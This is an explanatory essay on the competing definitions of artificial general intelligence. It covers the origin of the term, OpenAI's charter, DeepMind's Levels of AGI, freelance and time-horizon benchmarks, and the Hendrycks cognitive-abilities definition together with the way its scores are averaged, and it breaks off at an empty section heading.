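# What counts as artificial general intelligence: the competing definitions and whether it has arrived

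## Where the term came from and what a definition must specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can think and learn across as wide a range of subjects as a person can. The term also refers to the research that aims to build such a machine. Researchers disagree about what a system must do to qualify. Some would apply the term to any system that does most human tasks well. Others would reserve it for a system that learns new tasks as readily as people do, or for one that finds its own problems to work on. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, observes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

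### How the term arose

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races prepared for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Most of the paper concerns self-replicating factories that could produce weapons in a matter of hours. Gubrud discusses AI late in the paper, as a technology that might cause the same instability by itself. He used the term for systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over wherever industry or an army would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include managing a mine, flying an airplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious to qualify.

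About five years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI laboratory DeepMind, hit on the same three words. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a blog post of August 2011, recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on attempts to build AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would cause trouble, so he emailed friends for a better one and Legg sent back "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm. But the obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. (Goertzel gives 2005 as the year of the book; IBM gives 2007.)

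Legg's account, in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), agrees with Goertzel's. He wanted a name for the old dream of a machine that could do many different things, at a time when a typical system did only one, such as playing poker or turning text into speech. The usual name for these single-purpose systems is narrow AI, and they can be very advanced. Legg gives the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that does one kind of work and has had great scientific impact. Neither Legg nor Goertzel knew of Gubrud's paper until some years later.

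Legg thought he was naming a field of study. That suited Goertzel, who told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he wanted to separate the goal from any particular method of reaching it. He and Bruce Klein held a first workshop in Bethesda in 2006, and a yearly conference, open to every approach, followed from 2008. A loose name did no harm there and probably helped. Then people online began to ask when AGI would arrive, and the term came to mean a kind of machine, which, as Legg says, "needs a definition". He now wonders whether he should have supplied one. By the time the question came up, others had defined the term in their own ways, some of them thinking mainly of the upheaval such a machine would cause in society.

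### Some working vocabulary

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models or are built around one. A large language model is a program that learns by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that this is an unusual training task because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, whereas a plain chatbot returns one answer. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* gives booking a reservation and managing a calendar as examples of what an agent can do.

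A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and turns. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in a standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

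Superintelligence roughly means a system as general as AGI whose abilities far exceed what humans can reach. Legg says that he has tried several times to define it properly and that every attempt had serious problems. People often conflate AGI with superintelligence, but a system's generality is separate from how capable it is. Musser compares a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the earliest large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

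### The choices inside every definition

When Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out. Even a stated definition may omit details that largely determine whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) asks which humans and which tasks the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" refers to, and how much access and effort it assumes.

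The most basic choice in defining AGI is what to measure: tasks completed, mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, how quickly a system learns something new, whether it can find a problem worth solving, or its effects on the economy. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) plots well-known definitions on two axes, one running from doing to learning and the other showing how wide a scope each definition covers. A definition's wording doesn't reliably show what it measures. Two people can both write "human-level" when one is measuring output and the other is measuring how efficiently a system learns. Aguilera Briones puts their definitions in different families because a single system may do well on one measure and badly on the other.

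A definition must also specify which tasks count. Nobody expects a system to do all of them; Goertzel conceded from the start that no real intelligence is totally general, only more or less so. Gubrud's list included flying aircraft and running factories. Legg asks only for "cognitive things", so a system could qualify without doing any physical work, whereas one of the rival tests his interviewer put to him was whether a machine trained as a chef could cope in an unfamiliar kitchen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the forecasting site Metaculus has AGI questions that include robotics thresholds. Even a definition limited to mental tasks must settle who chooses the ones to test, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) regards as unsolved even in the more careful research definitions. This matters in practice because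 a company that picks the tasks for testing its own product can usually find a set that the product passes.

How capable a system must be to count as AGI depends heavily on which people it is compared with. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in 2023. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Legg sets a lower minimum, what people can typically do, and argues that a much higher bar would exclude many human beings, whom we do credit with general intelligence. At the other extreme, a definition quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires all human cognitive skills at a level above "the smartest humans", which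 no person who ever lived would meet. The gap between typical and skilled adults also varies by task. Both hold a conversation about equally well, but the typical adult cannot draft a contract, so a system could outperform that adult with a very poor one.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" is a sociological comparison rather than a definition, because people differ too much by culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities into one measure. That seems right as an objection to a mathematical theory of AGI. It is too strict for everyday purposes, since we license drivers and doctors against standards that someone had to choose. But it does show that anyone who defines AGI as "human-level" has to choose a standard and state that choice.

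Reliability gets less attention than it should. The psychologist Gary Marcus included it in his 2022 definition, which asks for "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Small error rates add up over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will complete a ten-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Anyone who defines AGI must also decide how to combine results across tasks. If scores are averaged, excellent mathematics can make up for an inability to read a simple diagram. Legg instead proposed, on the Google DeepMind podcast, a battery of perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, where failing any one would disqualify the system. If it passed, a team would spend a month or two, with permission to look inside it, searching for any cognitive task that people can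 typically do and it cannot. He compares the system only with typical people, which is lenient, but he tolerates almost no failures, and it is not obvious that any one person would get through the search without one.

Definitions of AGI perhaps most often leave out how much human help to allow. Help includes writing a careful prompt, building the harness, checking a draft and sending it back, and deciding what the problem is. Gubrud imagined a computer that could "conceptualize a problem" before reasoning its way to a solution. Sarma and colleagues, in a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, explicitly choose "measurable task performance rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". Aguilera Briones accepts definitions that count assisted performance and definitions that do not, but he considers a definition unusable if it does not say which, because a judge then cannot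 tell whether performance that a person had to coax out of the system counts.

Finally, a definition must specify whether results are enough. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) separates human-level intelligence, or thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, or thinking in the way they do. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the Google DeepMind researchers consider only what a system can do, not the process behind it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to devour the entire internet, so for him it matters how a system learns. Some go further and say that a machine without subjective experience only simulates intelligence, however well it scores. The argument for looking only at results is that anyone can check them, while the argument against is that understanding and a huge store of similar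 examples can produce the same results on familiar problems but will produce different ones on new problems.

The same system can pass or fail a definition of AGI on a given task depending on how much human help the definition allows. Suppose a lawyer tells a system who the parties to a commercial lease are, which risks worry the landlord and which clauses the local courts dislike, and the system then drafts the lease as well as the median property lawyer would. It passes on this task if the definition judges results, compares them with the median practitioner's and allows such instructions. Under a definition that differs only in ruling out that help, the system would have to work from what the client says. A client might write that she is letting her ground floor to her brother-in-law and wants no trouble. A competent lawyer would consider what happens if he stops paying, whether her mortgage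 lender has to consent and whether a lease is what she needs. If the system can start only after a person has worked through those questions, it fails.

Aguilera Briones ran a larger version of this exercise on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definition based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, psychological testing and learning efficiency did not, and the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that the systems had replaced labor. He chose and scored the definitions himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the result illustrates the problem but is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

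The dispute is partly about words. Legg finds that people whose forecasts differ from his by a decade sometimes expect the same events but use the term differently. Agreeing on a definition would not settle everything, though, because Sarma and colleagues found substantial disagreement even among people who share a definition and look at the same data.

Most of the dispute is over four definitions. The most familiar is broad task performance, the ability to do a wide range of the tasks that people set. OpenAI's charter uses a version of it, "most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the range of mental abilities that a well-educated adult has. François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how well a system learns new tasks relative to the knowledge and practice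 it started with. The fourth definition, self-directed problem solving, allows the least human help, since the system must notice, choose and frame problems as well as solve them. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argue instead that general intelligence is the wrong target.

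## AGI as performing most human tasks

Under broad task performance, a system counts as AGI if it can do most of the work that people do, regardless of how it does the work or whether it has anything like a mind. In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his condition for passing: "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans." The fraction of those jobs that machines could do would measure progress.

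*What is AGI?* (2013), an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ranks Nilsson's employment test as harder than two better-known ones. In the coffee test, a robot must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In Goertzel's robot college student test, it must enroll at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. Each of these tests requires a single accomplishment, whereas Nilsson's covers jobs across a whole labor market. Many of the sample jobs listed in Nilsson's lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), are physical. A system that exists only as software would fail at those, however well it wrote or reasoned.

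OpenAI adopted the best-known version in its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because the system has to do the work better than people, but looser because "most" could leave nearly half of all valuable work undone. In *Do we already have AGI?*, which predates GPT-6 Astra, Todd takes the charter to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, and says that this has clearly not happened. "Almost any" is a much stricter standard than "most", though either reading of the charter can be defended.

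The charter makes a serious promise that depends on this loose phrase. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The company has not tightened the wording since. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI.

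### Levels of AGI

The most developed version of the definition comes from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing definitions before offering their own. They liked that OpenAI's charter defines AGI without reference to mechanism and uses economic value, which can be measured. But they objected that some abilities that plainly involve intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional understanding, have no clear price. They also thought the charter implied that a system must be deployed to count as AGI, even though law or custom might keep a capable system from being used. They guessed that OpenAI did not mean to include physical labor, since the company had closed its robotics division in 2021.

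From this review they drew six principles:

1. Judge what a system can do, not the process by which it does it.
2. Require both breadth and a standard of performance.
3. Count cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but do not require physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help.
4. Accept a demonstration of ability, without waiting for deployment.
5. Test on tasks that people value in real life, even where a machine cannot score the answers.
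6. Describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finish line.

The third principle requires a system to be able to learn new skills, which brings this definition closer to its rivals than its reputation suggests. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficient learning of new skills, while Morris and colleagues treat learning as one of the abilities a system must have. A system that couldn't learn new skills would fail both definitions, however many skills it already had.

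The levels form a grid. One axis is performance compared with people, and the other is generality, which is either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
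| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

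Above the first level, the percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, for instance, a system must match the median among adults who are literate and fluent in it. A general system's overall rating is the minimum level it reaches across most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated these chatbots Emerging AGI overall.

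The grid also shows how far apart other people's definitions are. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because of their breadth, which fits level 1. Legg's own definition, the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, fits level 2. Morris and colleagues put the definition in OpenAI's charter nearest to level 4, so definitions that judge AGI by results can still be three levels apart.

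A September 2025 revision of the paper renamed level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but did not reassess any systems. The examples in the grid and the statement that no public system had reached Competent AGI still date from 2023. People nevertheless cite the revision as if it were a new assessment. Todd, for example, reports that "even in its 2025 update" the paper puts current systems at Emerging.

According to *Defining AI Agents*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticized the two-valued generality axis and proposed five grades based on how many kinds of task a system masters. Their criticism is reasonable, because most of the change since 2023 has been among systems that are general by any ordinary standard but differ in the range of tasks they can handle.

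In DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Morris and Legg, instead propose testing mental faculties one at a time. They still judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how, but they compare it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, which is an easier standard than the median skilled practitioner. They also say that such tests cannot replace trials on the actual work a system will do.

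Morris and colleagues measure autonomy on a separate scale with six levels. At level 0 people do everything. At level 1 AI is a tool for sub-tasks, at level 2 it is a consultant that contributes when someone calls on it, and at level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4 the AI drives the work while a person gives guidance, and at level 5 it acts entirely on its own. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users still choose among them, and they may sensibly choose a low level for a very capable system. On this view, a system could be Expert AGI while someone uses it as a consultant. OpenAI's charter instead includes "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI, and people disagree about whether it belongs there.

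### The case for judging by results

Morris and colleagues agree with Alan Turing that whether a machine thinks is a separate question from what it can do. They consider what it can do easier to measure and more important for judging its effects. Researchers have no accepted method for testing whether a machine is conscious, so a definition that required consciousness could not be applied. It also seems unnecessary for a machine to work like a brain, since language models have become useful without learning the way children do.

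We do not inspect people's inner processes either. A firm that hires a bookkeeper looks at her record and perhaps gives her a trial month. Two bookkeepers may arrive at the same balance by quite different mental routes, and the firm has no reason to care. Anyone who wants to hold machines to a further requirement owes some account of why people are exempt from it. (The usual answer is that results alone do not reveal how a system reached them, or whether it would cope with something new.)

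Employment also depends on results, because an employer deciding whether to replace a worker compares output and price. Todd adds that a system able to do nearly everything a person can would be more like an expansion of the workforce than a tool, with much larger consequences for growth. The effect on growth also depends on what the system gets done.

Similar reasoning applies to safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and 42.4% on a similar benchmark, ExploitGym. If Astra broke into a server, the harm to the owner would be the same whether the model had understood the flaw or matched it to something in its training data. But OpenAI worried that the model might have encountered the older flaws before, so it built another test from recent ones. Even people who care only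 about results need to know whether the model would perform as well on flaws it hasn't seen.

### Scores on office and freelance work

If AGI is judged by results, the relevant evidence is how well systems perform work tasks. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported OpenAI's figures for Astra on three benchmarks of such tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete a workflow of several steps.

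The newspaper's report does not say whether an unfinished task earns partial credit, so its scores do not show that Astra can do nearly three-quarters of computer work or two-fifths of workflows. A score of 72.6% might mean that Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks and failed the rest, or that it got most of the way through nearly all of them. The second would be much less useful, since somebody has to redo an expense claim with a quarter of its entries missing. The report also gives no human score on any of the three tests, so we cannot tell whether Astra outperforms people at these tasks.

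The *Remote Labor Index* avoids the first problem by counting only finished work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past projects from freelancers, most of whom they found on the hiring site Upwork. The final set has 240 projects in fields that include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours. An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the same deliverable. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

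The researchers first tried scoring each project against a detailed checklist, but gave that up because a piece of design could meet every item and still be unprofessional. Their final method gives no credit for an almost-finished project. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects.

That was in October 2025. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported full completion rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.) The testers gave the agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticize each draft and send it back. Some of the improvement since 2025 may come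 from this better setup.

A leading system of mid-2026, with generous support, succeeded on about one freelance project in six, which is far short of "most". But the success rate had risen sixfold in those months, and the figures predate Astra, so they are weak evidence of what the best systems could do by October 2026.

The examples show how close failed work can come to being acceptable. One client wanted her engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design was much better than anything earlier models had made, but the prongs were crude and a jeweler would have rejected it. When asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was a misshapen block.

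That bathroom also complicates the claim that results are easy to check. Results are observable in principle, but it can take professional skill to check professional work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but badly overstated how good they were. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to catch the fake picture, and an AI that is weak at using such software will not do that reliably.

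### How often a system has to succeed

A completion rate describes a whole set of tasks, but how reliably a system does a particular job also matters. The best-known attempt to measure this reliability comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have been timed doing. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate.

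In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%. The first figure is a lower bound because METR has too few long tasks to measure horizons beyond 16 hours reliably. One could accurately describe the model as handling two days' work or a morning's work, depending on the success rate used.

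The horizon shrinks further at higher success rates. Between 50% and 80% success, it halves about 2.4 times. If we take 16 hours as exact and draw the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve through those two points, with task length on a logarithmic scale, the horizon is a little over an hour at 90%, just under half an hour at 95% and about four minutes at 99%. These are extrapolations, not METR's measurements, and the 99% figure is especially uncertain. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours and the 80% figure is unchanged, the curve is flatter and the horizons above 80% are even shorter.

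The success rate a model needs before it "can do the job" depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily someone can spot it. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and the result takes half an hour to check. If the model succeeds 80% of the time and the person redoes the failures, the person spends an average of 1.1 hours instead of three. Even at 50%, the average is only two hours. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can check the result in seconds and run the model again, so 50% may be enough, provided that the second attempt doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. But a pharmacist's assistant who is right only 80% of the time is a danger to the public.

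Even in the favorable cases, though, a person still checks the model's work and redoes some of it. The model is then a valuable tool, but it doesn't meet the charter's requirement of highly autonomous systems that outperform humans. To meet it, the model would have to succeed about as often as a competent worker under ordinary supervision. Competent workers also fail, and a time horizon doesn't measure how often. The right success rate varies by job, and the fairest standard is probably the rate of the people who now do the work, under the same conditions. Nobody has measured that rate for most occupations.

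A 16-hour horizon is also hard to interpret as the ability to do a 16-hour job, because a task's length seems to be a decent guide to its difficulty in software but a poor one across the wider range of work this definition of AGI covers. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on its freelance projects and found that it did not work, because the models' success rate did not fall as the projects got longer. The models could not do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing a piece of music, yet they took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours.

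### Which tasks make up "most"

This definition requires a list of tasks, and critics object that nobody has agreed on one. Two sets of economically valuable tasks can lead to opposite conclusions about how close AGI is. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues cited GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which industry experts grade professional tasks, as evidence that models were near parity with people at work such as writing, web search and administration, but the best agent scored 2.5% on their own benchmark.

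Neither set of tasks covers the whole economy. The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical labor, anything that requires dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimization. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents, for the research group Epoch AI. They expect higher scores to go with more practical usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean a system could take over a digital profession from end to end. Nilsson's test was about whole jobs, which may consist largely of less well-defined work between such tasks.

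Even if everyone agreed on a list of tasks, they would still have to decide how to weight them. Half the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or less, and the whole set is worth about $144,000. An agent that completed only the cheaper half would score 50% by number of projects but would earn at most $24,000, a sixth of the total. The phrase "economically valuable" in OpenAI's charter suggests weighting by money, but the price of a kind of work tends to fall once machines can do it cheaply. Work that only people can do then makes up a larger share of the remaining value, so a system could automate one occupation after another and never reach most of the value. Fixing prices at some date would prevent this, but the charter doesn't do that.

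Morris and colleagues concede most of the objection. They say they have not settled which tasks count, what share of them a system must master, or whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory, and they propose no benchmark. They argue that a complete list of tasks is impossible, and want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Testers would search for failures much as Legg proposed, but would tolerate more of them. If a system passed the large majority of tasks, including new ones, Morris and colleagues would treat it as general for practical purposes, reasoning that any undiscovered failures must be too peculiar to matter much. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since no individual person is good at everything either.

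This reply is reasonable for clear cases. Only a very contrived weighting could show that a system that fails five freelance projects in six does most such work, and if a later system passed every test a hostile team could devise over a year, few people would insist on seeing the list of tasks. The reply doesn't help much with cases in between. A system that did 60% of tasks by one count and 35% by another would be AGI or not depending on a choice of weights that nobody has yet made.

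## AGI as matching the range of human mental abilities

A definition of AGI can list the mental abilities that people bring to any job, rather than listing and weighting the jobs themselves. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues used this approach to define AGI as a system that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility here means the breadth of abilities, and proficiency means the skill in each. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence that the definition uses.

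The definition leaves out physical skills and economic value. The authors point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, so earnings are a poor sign of general intelligence. They also don't claim that their score predicts how much work a system could take over. The score covers what educated people can generally do, and most jobs also require specialized know-how.

### The theory and the tests

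In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Later researchers gave people large collections of tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that could explain such correlations. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three of these researchers, summarizes the results as a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as thinking quickly of words that rhyme, at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this scheme.

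Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory and made each worth 10% of the total score. A system that earns full marks in every ability scores 100% and counts as AGI. They published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8 | 9 |
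| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a set of patterns | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Watch a film and answer questions about it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
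| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after it has been rotated | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each broad ability has several parts, each with its own tests. For long-term memory storage, a tester might give the system a 3,000-word story or introduce several faces with names. The tester then opens a new session and, after the system has had the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences, asks about the plot or the names with internet search turned off. A system that can answer only while the story is still in its context window scores zero.

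One test of reasoning uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker picks the pattern that completes a grid. It uses two private sets of these puzzles and scores the system against a human population. A system below the median gets no points, one between the median and the 90th percentile gets one, and one at or above the 90th percentile gets two. The system is scored this way twice, once on verbal descriptions of the puzzles and once on images.

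The definition specifies tasks and gives examples, but it is not a fixed benchmark. Anyone can run the tests by hand and use better ones as they appear, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exact questions. But two careful testers may reach different scores.

Full marks also require more than "a well-educated adult" suggests, including competition algebra, multivariable calculus and a score at the 90th percentile on Raven's puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a person who has mastered everything on the list, rather than someone who merely has a degree. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose framework tests mental faculties one at a time, say that earlier efforts like Hendrycks's lack robust comparisons with human performance.

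### How to average the scores

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and none of the gain came from long-term memory or speed. The total is a plain average, so GPT-5's strengths offset its lack of lasting memory. Its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because it scored zero for long-term memory storage.

If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 1 out of 10 and nothing else changed, the plain average would rise from 57% to 58%, while the geometric mean would rise from zero to about 49%. The plain average barely reflects the difference between no lasting memory and a little, and the geometric mean exaggerates it.

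*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines a range of averages. Each one raises the ten scores to a power *p*, averages the results and then takes the *p*-th root. This gives the plain average when *p* is 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. The harmonic mean is stricter than the geometric mean and would give about 37% in the example where GPT-5's memory score is 1. Fourati's measure is the average over every value of *p* from −1 to 1. A system with ten equal scores gets the same result at every *p*, but the more uneven the scores are, the more the result drops as *p* falls. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

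Fourati calculates those figures from a score of 58% for GPT-5, not the published 57%, and replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that the formulas still work. The replacement gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although the true value is zero. The combined measure changes much less, and is about 22% with the published scores and real zeros.

Fourati also points out that GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, is much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a benchmark's designers choose how hard to make it, and GPT-5 would have scored lower on a harder set of puzzles.

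The choice of average affects how close a system appears to be to AGI, but not which systems count as AGI, because every one of these averages reaches 100% only when all ten scores are at their maximum. Someone who sees GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% may conclude that AGI is a model or two away, but probably wouldn't if the figures for the same two models were 7% and 24%.

Penalizing uneven scores is reasonable when other abilities depend on the missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired because it remembered nothing, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. But the penalty applies equally to any missing ability. A person deaf from birth who lost only the ten points for auditory processing would have a plain average of 90%. Fourati's measure would give her about 36% if her zero counts as a real zero,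 and her geometric mean would be zero, yet she would still have general intelligence. Lasting memory matters more than hearing because so much other learning depends on it, but an averaging formula that treats all ten abilities alike cannot reflect that.

### Strengths that hide missing abilities

A language model's context window is the amount of material it can consider at once. A programmer can put an entire codebase into a long window, and the model will answer questions about it much like a colleague who has worked on it for months, but it has to read everything again in a new session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because the model uses its strong working memory to make up for its lack of long-term memory. They object that long windows take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and are not enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated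 experience.

The paper's other example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and places them in the context window before answering. Many systems use this to compensate for a model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training. It also makes it easier to overlook that the model has no record of its own experiences that it can update. As a real remedy, the paper suggests a memory module that would keep adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set in training, in response to new experiences.

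Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and a model tested alone may behave quite differently from the product people use. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software and tools around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also admit that it would invalidate some tests. For example, if a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures only how well it searches. At a minimum, they say, the people a system is compared with should have the same tools.

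Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, goes further and compares testing a model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding her to write. But notes replace only part of what memory does. An assistant in an accounts office can look up which invoice format a client prefers. After six months she also knows which discrepancies are worth a phone call, something she may never have thought to write down. A system with a notes file could match her on invoice formats fairly easily but would have much more trouble judging when to call. The objection to contortions is therefore stronger for skills than for facts.

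The memory tests do not fully settle what counts as a contortion. They exclude "external tools", with internet search as the example, but the proposed memory module would presumably be allowed. A notes file that the harness saves and reloads could be classified either way: a tester who treats it as part of the system might award several of the ten points for long-term storage, while one who treats it as an external tool would award none.

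### Google DeepMind's taxonomy

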